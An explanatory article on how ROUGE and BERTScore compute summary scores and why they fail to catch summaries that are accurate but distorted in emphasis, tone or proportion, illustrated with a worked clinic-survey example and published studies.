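# Why ROUGE and BERTScore miss summaries that are accurate but distorted in emphasis

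## What does a summary metric compare, and when is an accurate summary distorted?

Paying people to judge thousands of computer-generated summaries is slow and expensive, so developers of summarisation programs rely on metrics, which are formulas that give each summary a score. Two of the most widely used are ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, and BERTScore, which followed in 2019. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with one written by a person. BERTScore compares the same two texts but also matches words with similar meanings. A summary can mislead even when every sentence is true, because it can give the wrong weight to parts of the original or change its tone. Neither metric measures weight or tone directly, so we need evidence to tell whether their scores reflect such distortion.

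### What goes into the formula

The source is the text, or set of texts, that someone wants summarised. The reference is a summary that a person wrote and that serves as the standard. The candidate is the summary under test. An invented survey of a clinic supplies one source, one reference and three candidates:

- Source: of 100 patients surveyed, 90 praised a new clinic and 10 complained about long waits.
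- Reference: "Most patients praised the new clinic, but a few complained about long waits."
- Summary A: "The clinic was well liked overall, though some people had to wait."
- Summary B: "A few patients complained about long waits at the new clinic."
- Summary C: "Most patients praised the new clinic."

Summary A is balanced and uses its own words. B and C are one-sided in opposite directions, but neither contains a false statement, since a few patients did complain and most did praise the clinic. B also repeats much more of the reference's wording than A, which repeats very little, and this matters a lot when a score depends on shared words.

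*DocAsRef* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2022) sorts metrics by their inputs. A reference-based metric is calculated from the candidate and a reference, while a reference-free metric is calculated from the candidate and the source. ROUGE and BERTScore are both ordinarily reference-based. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) defines a metric for generated text in general as a function *f*(*x*, *x̂*) of a reference *x* and a candidate *x̂*, so the source is not an input.

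Suppose the survey had gone the other way, with 10 patients praising the clinic and 90 complaining, and nobody had updated the reference. The reference would now be false, but every candidate would keep the same score, because the patients' answers can affect the score only through the reference.

Comparing a candidate with a reference makes sense because most of a long source does not belong in a summary, and the reference writer has already picked out the key facts and put them in a compact form. Bao and colleagues give this as the reason why reference-based metrics have historically done better than reference-free ones. However, references are expensive, and many collections of texts offer only one per source, as Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. A text usually has many acceptable summaries, so comparison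 with a single reference can penalise a candidate that is different but just as good, such as Summary A.

Both metrics produce precision, recall and F1 scores. Precision is the share of the candidate that has a match in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that has a match in the candidate. If a candidate has 10 words, a reference has 20, and 8 words match, precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and recall is 8/20, or 0.4. A very short candidate can have high precision while leaving out most of the reference, and a very long one can have high recall by including everything. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.53, below the ordinary average of 0.6, because the harmonic mean lies closer to the lower figure.

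In BERTScore, words can match to different degrees. The metric compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words in context. "Cold" has different embeddings in "a cold reception" and "she caught a cold" because the neighbouring words differ. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and lower as they diverge. "Waits" and "queues" can therefore count as a near match, although they share almost no letters.

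### False statements, missing content and distorted emphasis

A summary is factually consistent when the source supports every statement in it. Wang and colleagues test this by answering questions about the summary's content, first from the summary and then from the source, and checking whether the answers agree. They also show that counting shared words can miss a false statement. Adding "not" to the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all of its words and word pairs unchanged.

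*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists four kinds of false statement. A summary of the clinic survey could add something that the source (which the paper calls the "reference document") does not support, such as a plan to hire more doctors. It could get a name or number wrong, such as reporting 60 satisfied patients. It could use a wrong verb or adjective that changes how things relate, such as saying that the clinic complained about the patients. Or it could contradict the source by stating that nobody complained. The first category also covers opinions and biases that a reader could not confirm from the source, so a summary that called the waits "disgraceful" would count as factually inconsistent, although this is close to slant.

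Missing content is a different problem from distorted emphasis. Every summary leaves things out, and an omission is a fault only when the reader needed the missing information. None of the three clinic summaries mentions that 100 patients took part, so a reader of summary A knows less than a reader of the source but does not form a wrong belief about the clinic.

A factually consistent summary has distorted emphasis when its selection of content, the weight it gives each part, or its tone creates a wrong impression. This often happens through omission. B leaves out the praise, so a reader will probably infer that the clinic is unpopular. But a summary can also distort without leaving out either point. "Some patients praised the new clinic, but others complained about long waits" is true and includes both, yet it makes a 90 to 10 result look like an even split. This sentence would pass both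 a check for false statements and a checklist of topics.

Extractive summarisers copy sentences or clauses unchanged from the source, but their summaries can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had annotators examine 1,600 such summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. The annotators found at least one of five faults in 30.3% of them. Most of these faults came from pronouns or connecting words that had lost their context, as when a summary opens with "But" and omits the statement it contrasts with. Another 4.9% of the summaries had no such problem and still misled. One of them could leave the reader believing that a group of football players and professional wrestlers had won an eating contest and finished 13 pounds of steak. The 4.9% figure is rough, since the annotators could mark anything that gave them a wrong impression, but it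 shows that ordinary readers noticed misleading summaries even when the text was copied word for word.

### Sentiment shift, skewed coverage and framing

Researchers have measured distorted emphasis in three main ways. The simplest is to check for a sentiment shift, where the summary is more positive or negative in tone than the source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models, since superseded, summarize 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. A language model then labeled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases on average. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and no model turned positive into negative, or the reverse, in more than 2.2% of its summaries of either interviews or reviews.

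One of their examples shows how debatable a single case can be. A customer praises a tablet at length for its price, speed, light weight and choice of apps, then complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and returns it. The machine's summary keeps the apps and the customisation, drops the rest of the praise and spends most of its words on the faults. A language model, choosing among three labels, rated the review neutral and the summary negative. That change cannot settle whether the summary is distorted, because the customer did return the tablet, "disappointed", and some readers would call the summary a fair account of where the review ends up.

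Coverage means which points, parts or viewpoints of the source reach the summary, and in what proportion. Alessa and colleagues approximated it by position. They cut each source into thirds, measured how close the summary's embedding was to that of each third, and flagged a summary when it was closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than 0.05. On average, 5.94% of summaries were flagged. Position is an imperfect proxy for importance, because some writers put the main point first, and a summary that follows their emphasis isn't distorted.

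Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for differences in emphasis without having to decide what deserves emphasis. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a second version of each with the gender changed, and had four models summarise both versions. The two records were otherwise identical, so any systematic difference in what the summaries stressed had to come from the model. Google's Gemma wrote that a man had a "complex medical history" but that the matching woman had only a medical history. It named a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but called the matching woman's conditions "health complications". Rickman also searched the summaries for medical conditions that were not in the records and found only 18 in about 1.6 million possible instances, so the differences came mainly from leaving things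 out of the women's summaries and hardly at all from invention. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes, so the fault is not inevitable.

Framing, which means steering the reader's interpretation of the same facts by selection, omission or wording, is the hardest of the three to identify. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compare two one-sentence summaries of a news story. The human-written one reports that, according to a study, sellers in South Africa had passed off donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Pastorino and Moosavi regard both as compatible with the facts, and they argue that standard metrics largely miss the difference. But "growing" is a borderline case, because if the article doesn't mention the affair spreading,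 the word is an unsupported claim as well as a slant. Framing is also difficult to label on a large scale. When a jury of three language models marked summaries as free of framing, human experts disagreed in 16.3% of cases.

The three measures overlap, and all of them would flag summary B because its tone is negative, it covers only the minority, and it presents the clinic as a place with a problem.

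### Why emphasis matters to the reader

Readers can correct a lopsided summary only if they have the source, and it is becoming common to read the summary alone. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents worldwide said they used chatbots for news every week, and 34% of those users asked for summaries. In the 27 markets where the survey covered clicking through, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often went on to the original. By their own account, about half of the users in those markets do not routinely see the source.

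A summary's emphasis also changes what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. Each page had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of the summary's emphasis, even though participants also saw ordinary search results. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

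Alessa's group later tested the effect on shoppers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or machine summaries of them. Of the summary readers, 84% said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, so the 32-point gap is closer to a worst case than to an average. The stakes are higher in social care. Rickman notes that care managers use such records to decide how quickly to act, so a woman whose summary plays down her illnesses may wait longer for help.

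### Proportion to the source as a working standard

Judging whether emphasis is distorted requires a standard for undistorted emphasis. The most natural standard is proportion, meaning that each viewpoint should have about the same weight in the summary as in the source. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) gives a strict version, in which each group's share of the summary's content should equal its share of the source. A meets the standard of proportion. It softens the complaint a little, since having to wait is milder than complaining about long waits, but the overall picture is right. C fails by leaving out 10 patients in 100, and B fails much more seriously by leaving out 90.

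The reference uses six words for the praise and seven for the complaint, although nine times as many patients praised the clinic. Its weighting is right almost entirely because of "most" and "a few", so proportion here cannot mean a share of the words. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise observe that recent language models can use such words in summaries to show how much of the source a sentence represents. This is one reason they prefer a standard of equal coverage to strict proportion. Proportion is also open to dispute because some rare facts matter a great deal. A summary of drug trials, for example, ought to mention a rare but fatal side effect, however few patients had it. Proportion is a reasonable standard for an opinion survey like the clinic's, where the numbers are the main finding.

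## How does ROUGE reach its score, and where does emphasis drop out?

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed the metric of the same name (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) as a substitute for human judges. Grading summaries by hand on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation of summarisation programs sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin therefore adapted a method from machine translation, where the BLEU metric already scored translations by the word sequences they shared with a human translation. ROUGE is still in use, and *Preserving What Matters* (2026) catalogues the failures of evaluations that combine it with a language model as judge.

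ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

### Counting shared words

For each distinct word, ROUGE-1 counts how often it occurs in the reference and in the candidate, and keeps the smaller number. Researchers call this rule clipping, and Deutsch and Roth (2020) write it as a minimum of two counts in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*. If the reference contains "clinic" once and the candidate is just "clinic" repeated ten times, clipping counts one match and lowers precision from 1 to 0.1.

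The clipped counts add up to the number of matches, *M*. If the reference has *m* words and the candidate has *n*, recall is *M* ÷ *m*, precision is *M* ÷ *n*, and F1 simplifies to 2*M* ÷ (*m* + *n*).

Lin's first version of ROUGE reported recall alone. The conference capped the length of summaries, so nobody could raise recall by writing longer ones. In *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*, Lin (2005) added precision and F1 for tasks without a fixed length. In *Rogue Scores*, a review of 2,834 papers that report ROUGE, Grusky (2023) notes that F1 on full-length summaries is now standard, so the scores below are F1 unless noted.

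The clinic reference, "Most patients praised the new clinic, but a few complained about long waits", has 13 words. Summary A has 12 words, and only "the" and "clinic" are in the reference, so its F1 is 4 ÷ 25, or 0.16. Summary B has 11 words, and all but "at" are in the reference, so its F1 is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83. Summary C has six words, and all are in the reference, so its F1 is 12 ÷ 19, or 0.63.

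### Pairs and word order

ROUGE-2 does the same calculation with pairs of adjacent words. The reference has 12 pairs, from "most patients" to "long waits". A shares none of them. B has 10 pairs and shares six, and C has five and shares all five.

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a candidate shares with the reference, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Lin compares it with ROUGE-2 using the reference sentence "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so they tie on ROUGE-2 although they mean opposite things. On ROUGE-L, the first scores 0.75 because it has three of the four reference words in the right order, and the second scores 0.5 because it has two. In the clinic example, the longest sequence that B shares with the reference is the six words "a few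 complained about long waits". C's longest shared sequence is also six words, and A's is two.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (balanced, own words) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B (complaint only) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| C (praise only) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The only balanced summary comes last in every column. The variants also disagree about which of the one-sided summaries is better, for reasons unrelated to the survey. B has "few patients complained" where the reference has "few complained", and it mentions the clinic at the end. Both differences break up matching word pairs and sequences. C copies the reference's opening, and its short length helps its precision. On recall alone, B would beat C on ROUGE-2 by 0.50 to 0.42 and tie it on ROUGE-L.

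For multi-sentence summaries, Lin's ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and pools the words that match. If one candidate sentence contains the first and second words of a five-word reference sentence, and another contains the first, third and fifth, the reference sentence has four matches out of five. Software differs on this, and Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* offers both the pooled version and one that ignores sentence breaks. When Grusky tested summaries made of the first three sentences of news articles, ignoring the breaks lowered ROUGE-L by 11 points out of 100.

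Writers can show emphasis by putting the main point first, but pooling discards that order too. If a summary opens with the complaints and ends with the praise, swapping those two sentences leaves its pooled ROUGE-L unchanged. Its ROUGE-1 also stays the same, because ROUGE-1 ignores order.

### Word count stands in for importance

Summary B omits the opinion of 90 patients, yet it lacks only three of the reference's words: "most", "praised" and "but". Summary C omits the opinion of 10 patients and lacks seven. The much worse omission therefore lowers the ROUGE-1 score less. B also matches "patients" and "the new clinic" in the reference's praise, because reporting the complaint requires the same words to say who complained and where.

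Every matched word adds the same amount to F1, 2 ÷ (*m* + *n*), whether it is "most" or "the". Wang and colleagues point out that metrics of this kind weigh all parts of a text equally, even when a small fraction of the words carries most of the meaning. The weight of a point from the source is therefore proportional to the number of words the reference writer used for it. The clinic reference uses six words for the praise and seven for the complaint, so the two have nearly equal weight, whatever the survey found.

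A small edit to the reference can reverse the order of B and C, even though the survey and the candidates stay the same. Suppose the reference ended three words earlier, with "Most patients praised the new clinic, but a few complained." It would still be true and balanced, but C would score 0.75 on ROUGE-1 and B only 0.67.

*ROUGE-K* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a summary that shares a longer but unimportant phrase with the reference outscores one that contains an essential keyword. It warns that developers who follow the score may build programs that favour long, minor phrases over essential words.

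ROUGE is especially likely to miss distorted proportions, because proportion often depends on very few words, here "most" and "a few". The sentence from the previous section that turned the survey into an even split, "Some patients praised the new clinic, but others complained about long waits", changes only those words. It scores 0.80 on ROUGE-1, 0.70 on ROUGE-2 and 0.80 on ROUGE-L. The only higher score is summary B's on ROUGE-1, and summary A, which gets the proportions right, scores far lower.

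A summary can also use the right words in the wrong places. "A few patients praised the new clinic, but most complained about long waits" is false because it reverses the survey's result, yet it contains exactly the same 13 words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1. Its ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L fall only to 0.75 and 0.77, still higher than those of any of the three true summaries in the table. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes the same effect with a factually wrong answer about the Apollo 11 mission, which would score well because it shares most of its phrases with the correct answer.

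### How far recall helps

When a reference covers both sides, a candidate that omits one loses ROUGE recall. A balanced summary that stays close to the reference, such as "Most patients praised the clinic, but a few complained about waits," scores 0.92 on ROUGE-1, 0.73 on ROUGE-2 and 0.92 on ROUGE-L, higher than both B and C on all three. If every program used the reference's vocabulary, ROUGE would usually rank a balanced summary above a one-sided one.

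However, even this summary scores lower than the false reversal on ROUGE-1 and slightly lower on ROUGE-2. The protection also disappears when a candidate uses its own words, as A does, because the formula cannot distinguish a missing point from a paraphrased one.

A single 13-word reference is a harsh test, but Lin designed ROUGE to compare programs by their average scores, and tested it on up to 624 summaries per program. Averaging over that many summaries will tend to even out accidents of wording, but not consistent habits. A program that always rephrases will lose points on every summary, while one that regularly changes "most" to "some" will lose very few on any of them.

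### Stemming and stopwords

Stemming removes word endings, so that "waits" and "wait" count as the same word. This gives summary A a third match and raises its ROUGE-1 from 0.16 to 0.24. ROUGE-2 stays at 0 because the words next to "wait" in A differ from those in the reference. Stemming doesn't match "liked" with "praised" or "people" with "patients", and most of A's rewording is of this kind. Lin's slides from the 2004 workshop list matching synonyms and paraphrases as future work.

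The other common setting deletes stopwords, very frequent words that supposedly carry little content. A typical list, Snowball's *An English stop word list*, includes "the", "a" and "about", but also "most", "few", "some" and "but". With that list, the clinic reference and the false reversal both shrink to "patients praised new clinic complained long waits", so the reversal now scores a perfect 1 on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as well as on ROUGE-1. Summary B, which omits the majority, rises from 0.83 to 0.92 on ROUGE-1. ROUGE's own list was longer, with about 600 entries, and according to Google's documentation it even included numbers.

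Lin's package keeps stopwords by default, which Deutsch and Roth describe as by far the more common choice. Lin found that deleting them usually brought ROUGE closer to human judgements, plausibly because a summary can collect many matches on "the" and "of" without containing any of the right content. But deleting stopwords also removes the words that tell a reader how many patients were happy.

Readers often cannot tell which version of ROUGE produced a published score. Only 5% of the papers in Grusky's review list their ROUGE settings, and some of the packages Grusky tested delete stopwords by default. The settings also matter for rankings. In Grusky's test on news summaries, stemming raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points out of 100 and deleting stopwords lowered it by 2.21, while the average gap between the five leading systems was 0.50. *CiteBench* (2022) reports that switching software packages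 raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points, mainly because only one of the packages applied stemming by default.

### More than one reference

Lin writes in the slides, "Everyone has his/her own good summary." Collecting several references addresses this by giving a candidate more chances to match. Suppose a second person summarises the clinic survey as "Nearly everyone liked the clinic, though some had to wait too long." Summary A shares eight words with this reference and scores 0.67 against it on ROUGE-1, while B scores 0.26 and C 0.22.

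The final score depends on how the software combines the scores from the two references. The 2004 paper takes the best match, which gives B 0.83, A 0.67 and C 0.63. A is now ahead of C, but B keeps its high score from the first reference. The 2005 package takes the average by default, which Lin recommends for summaries. This gives B 0.55, C 0.43 and A 0.41, so A, the balanced summary, is last again, but only narrowly. The second reference helps A a great deal, but B, which ignores 90% of the patients, still scores highest under both rules.

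Using several references can also bring importance into the score more directly. Lin's original formula for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 adds up the matches over all the references, so a word that many writers used counts many times. If ten people summarised the survey, and all ten mentioned the praise but only three mentioned the waits, words of praise would count more. This is the closest that standard ROUGE comes to measuring emphasis. It relies on the writers using similar words and following the source in what they include, and it needs more writers than most projects can pay for. Lin had only two to four human summaries per source.

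### Giving some words more weight

*Exploring Content Selection in Summarization of Novel Chapters* (2020) replaces ROUGE's equal weighting, giving rare words more weight than common ones when it matches sentences in a novel to sentences in a summary. That suits a task where names and unusual nouns identify a scene. The same weighting would make the problem worse for the clinic survey, because "most" and "few" are common words and would count for even less.

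*WIDAR* (2022) weights each sentence of the reference by how well it covers the source and how far it repeats other sentences. This could correct a reference that devotes a whole sentence to a side issue. But the weights apply to whole sentences and always add up to the number of sentences. The clinic reference is a single sentence, so its weight would be 1 and the score would be the same as in plain ROUGE. *WIDAR* cannot weight a majority view and a minority view differently when they share a sentence, as they often do in a short summary.

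*HighRES* (2019) goes further and drops the reference. Several readers highlight the important parts of the source, and a word counts for more if more of them marked it. This is closer to the standard of proportion, because the weights come from people looking at the source itself. But the method still depends on shared vocabulary, and *HighRES* acknowledges that it penalises summaries that do not reuse the source's words. Summary A shares only one word with the survey text, "clinic", so it would again score close to zero.

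## Does comparing meanings, as BERTScore does, restore the emphasis?

ROUGE ranks summary A last largely because A has "well liked" where the reference has "praised". BERTScore should reduce that penalty, since it gives credit for words with similar meanings. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the problem in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the translation metric that Lin adapted, scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence shares more words with the reference.

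### From embeddings to a score

BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. It first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or, for words missing from the model's vocabulary, pieces of words. The model then converts each token into an embedding, and each of its successive layers produces its own version of the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues use an intermediate layer, the 17th of 24 in the large RoBERTa model that they recommend for English. They picked the layers whose scores agreed best with people's ratings of machine translations. A translation is supposed to convey everything in the original, so agreement with those ratings is little evidence that a score reflects a good choice of what to include.

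The metric then calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the candidate. If the reference has *m* tokens and the candidate has *n*:

- Recall is the sum of each reference token's highest similarity to any candidate token, divided by *m*.
- Precision is the sum of each candidate token's highest similarity to any reference token, divided by *n*.

F1 combines the two as it does in ROUGE.

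Two options change BERTScore's results. The first gives rare words more weight than common ones. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references in the test set that contain it, so if "most" appears in 20 of 100 references and "praised" in 2, "most" counts for about two fifths as much. Zhang and colleagues found that this weighting clearly helped with image captions but made little or no difference for translations, and they recommend choosing the setting to suit the material. It is a poor choice for measuring emphasis because it would reduce the influence of "most" and "few", as the rarity-weighted version of ROUGE would.

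The second option, rescaling, makes the scores easier to read. Raw scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues estimated the bottom of that band by averaging the scores of a million random sentence pairs, and used this average as a baseline, *b*. A raw score *s* becomes (*s* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*). For one German-to-English translation system, they report a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, which is the average score for two unrelated English sentences with the scoring model they used.

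Raw scores can therefore be far too high. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024), in *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, collected about 800 Arabic tweets on mental health that Google Translate had seriously mistranslated. In one, "I want to live by myself" became "I want to live for myself". These translations averaged 0.91 on raw BERTScore and 0.51 after rescaling. But rescaling never changes which of two candidates scores higher, so it cannot correct a ranking that favours a distorted summary.

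### A worked example

The table below applies the method to part of the clinic example. The rows are four words from the reference's praise, and the columns are three words from summary A's praise and four words from summary B, which contains no praise. The similarities are made up, and bold marks the best match in each row for each summary.

| Reference word | A: clinic | A: well | A: liked | B: few | B: patients | B: complained | B: clinic |
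|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| most | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.45 | **0.80** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| patients | **0.55** | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.95** | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| praised | 0.45 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.35 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.45 |
| clinic | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | **0.95** |

For A, recall is (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 4, or 0.70. Precision uses the highest number in each of A's columns, (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.80) ÷ 3, or 0.78. F1 is 0.74. The same words would score only 0.29 on ROUGE-1, because "clinic" is the only exact match. BERTScore gives A most of the credit it deserves for its rewording, counting "liked" as a good match for "praised".

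B's recall and precision are both 0.86, so its F1 is also 0.86, compared with 0.50 on ROUGE-1. B is still ahead, although the gap has shrunk from 0.21 to 0.12. A real model could rank the summaries differently, but the reason for B's high score would be the same. BERTScore matches every reference word to its nearest neighbour in the candidate, however poor the match, so an omission never lowers the score by its full weight. B omits the opinion of 90 patients, but "praised" still scores 0.75 for its match with "complained", and "most" scores 0.80 for its match with "few".

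This partial credit also affects texts that share only their subject. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of metrics for simplified legal texts, tested whether metrics gave unrelated sentences a score of zero. It reports that none passed, including BERTScore. The likely reason is that the sentences shared legal vocabulary, which can make their embeddings similar even when their meanings are unrelated.

### Repetition, weight and word order

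In A's columns, "well" and "liked" both have "praised" as their best match. BERTScore lets any number of tokens share a match, whereas ROUGE, as Deutsch and Roth note, pairs each token with at most one other. That makes BERTScore worse than ROUGE at detecting emphasis distorted by repetition. Suppose a candidate copied the clinic reference and then added "A few complained about long waits" twice more. It would be true, but it would mention the minority three times and the majority once. ROUGE-1 would count the repeated words only once, so precision would fall to 13 ÷ 25 and F1 to 0.68. In BERTScore, every repeated word would closely match a word in the reference, so F1 would stay close to 1.

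Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore's matching with optimal matching, which limits how much any one token can be matched, and found that optimal matching was not consistently better. But they tested on translations, which seldom repeat a point, so the comparison could not show much about repetition in summaries.

Unless the user turns on rarity weighting, BERTScore, like ROUGE, weights a point by how many words the reference writer gave it, not by the survey's 90 to 10 result. When there are several references, BERTScore takes the best score, so a one-sided summary can score well if just one reference leans the same way.

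Embeddings help most with word order. The false summary in which "a few" patients praised the clinic and "most" complained got a perfect ROUGE-1 score. BERTScore would give it a score at least a little lower, since "most" has a different embedding next to "complained" than next to "patients praised". Zhang and colleagues tested this on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that includes pairs with swapped words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685 and ROUGE-L 0.536. The two were much closer on ordinary question pairs, at 0.761 and 0.740.

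A version of BERT trained on scrambled pairs reached 0.831 on the same test, so embeddings can support a better judgement than BERTScore gets from them by matching nearest neighbours.

### Why opposites count as near matches

The made-up 0.75 between "praised" and "complained" reflects a real property of embeddings. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so it learns similar representations for words that fit the same slot. For example, "great" and "terrible" fit equally well in "The food was ___". In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by their similarity to a reference. One translation had replaced "the German language" with "English", which reversed the point of a sentence about access to jobs in Germany. Human judges ranked it 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st.

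The model retains some of this distinction. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) trained classifiers to detect what it calls polarity, a property close to negation, from BERT embeddings, and they were right 97.75% of the time. Eight of the numbers in each embedding, which has 768 in the standard version of BERT, were enough to reach 95% of that accuracy. Cosine similarity uses all the numbers at once, so a difference concentrated in a few will usually change it very little. This is a plausible explanation for BERTScore's difficulty with opposites, and it fits the observation in *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, that embedding metrics may treat a sentence and its negation as similar.

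### Tests on reversed meaning

The most direct test of tone comes from machine translation. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, altered each of 100 restaurant reviews by hand in four ways: changing a harmless word, replacing a word with one of the opposite tone, doing both, and turning the review into nonsense. They scored each version against the original review. After a single change that reversed the tone, the average BERTScore was still 0.85. For all three metrics, the average after a tone reversal was within 0.03 of the average after a harmless change. In one example, the reference was "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza". Changing "best" to "worst" gave 0.86, and changing "crusted" to "layer" gave 0.90.

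BERTScore did better on real mistranslations. Saadany and Orăsan also took 1,400 English tweets that Twitter's tool had translated into other languages, translated them back into English, and scored the results. Average scores fell steadily as sentiment errors increased, probably because translations that get the tone wrong often get other words wrong too. Individual scores were much less reliable. A tweet about "happiness" that came back as one about "anger" scored 0.89, while an acceptable translation that began "My love is like clouds" instead of "Sweetie like clouds" scored 0.52.

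The same group then measured how well the metrics agreed with people's judgments. For *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021), annotators rated how well 400 translated tweets preserved the original sentiment. In 300 of them, the only errors were in words that carry sentiment. No metric had a correlation above 0.39 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

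Their remedy uses a dictionary that scores each word's sentiment from −1 to 1. It finds the gap in sentiment between the two texts' unmatched words and multiplies the metric's score by 1 minus half that gap. "Happiness" scores 0.856 and "anger" −0.669, so half the gap is 0.76, and a BERTScore of 0.85 falls to 0.20. This raised BERTScore's correlation with the ratings to 0.59. But the correction depends on individual words, so it missed the difference between "I was saddened by him" and "I made him sad". It would probably also miss the change from "most patients praised" to "some patients praised", because "most" and "some" carry almost no sentiment.

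A high score is unsurprising when only one word in a sentence has changed. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) instead tested whole conclusions written by language models. The models wrote a conclusion for each of 81 published medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, using the abstracts of those studies. They then repeated the task with abstracts whose factual claims had been negated, and they accepted the false evidence and wrote false conclusions. A panel of three other language models, whose grades agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, gave Gemini Flash 2.5 an average of 3.16 out of 5 for the conclusions based on true abstracts and 1.01 for those based on negated ones. BERTScore gave them 0.855 and 0.845. For five of the seven model configurations, BERTScore was slightly higher for the false conclusions, although these differences were all within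 the margin of error.

Even unrelated texts can get high raw scores, so a small drop is hard to interpret. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) instead measures how much of its own range a metric uses. It tests 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, each meant to change the law, such as replacing "must" with "may". One version of BERTScore gave an identical sentence 1.000, the edited sentence 0.982 and an unrelated sentence 0.193. The edit lowered the score by 0.018 out of a possible 0.807, or about 2% of the range. A simple measure of shared words fell by about 8% of its range, so by this standard BERTScore was less sensitive to a change in the law. BERTScore did always rank the identical sentence above the edited one, but two real summaries will also differ in wording, which can easily affect the score by more than 2%.

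Baral did not include harmless edits for comparison, so the test cannot show whether BERTScore treats a legal reversal differently from a change of style. The test did include replacing "all" with "some", which used only 15% of the range on average across 13 scoring methods, some of them far more sensitive than BERTScore. The clinic summary distorts the survey with a very similar but smaller change, replacing "most" with "some".

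## Do the scores measure shared information or shared topic?

Two summaries can have the same subject without containing the same information. Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, illustrate this with a tennis match. The reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday". One candidate, "Nadal lost to Federer", gives the same result in different words. Another, "Federer and Nadal's match was close", leaves out who won. ROUGE-1 recall is 0.5 for both, because each contains two of the reference's four words, the players' names.

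Deutsch and Roth set out to measure how much of a typical score comes from matches that reflect only a shared topic. The answer still matters because *References Matter* (2025) found that 79% of summarisation papers at recent conferences used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

### Breaking a score into links

Deutsch and Roth treat both metrics as sets of weighted links between the tokens of the reference and those of the candidate. A ROUGE-1 link joins two identical words and has a weight of 1, while the weight of a BERTScore link is the cosine similarity of its two tokens. Recall is the total weight of the links divided by the length of the reference. Because the total is a sum, one can calculate what share of it came from each kind of link.

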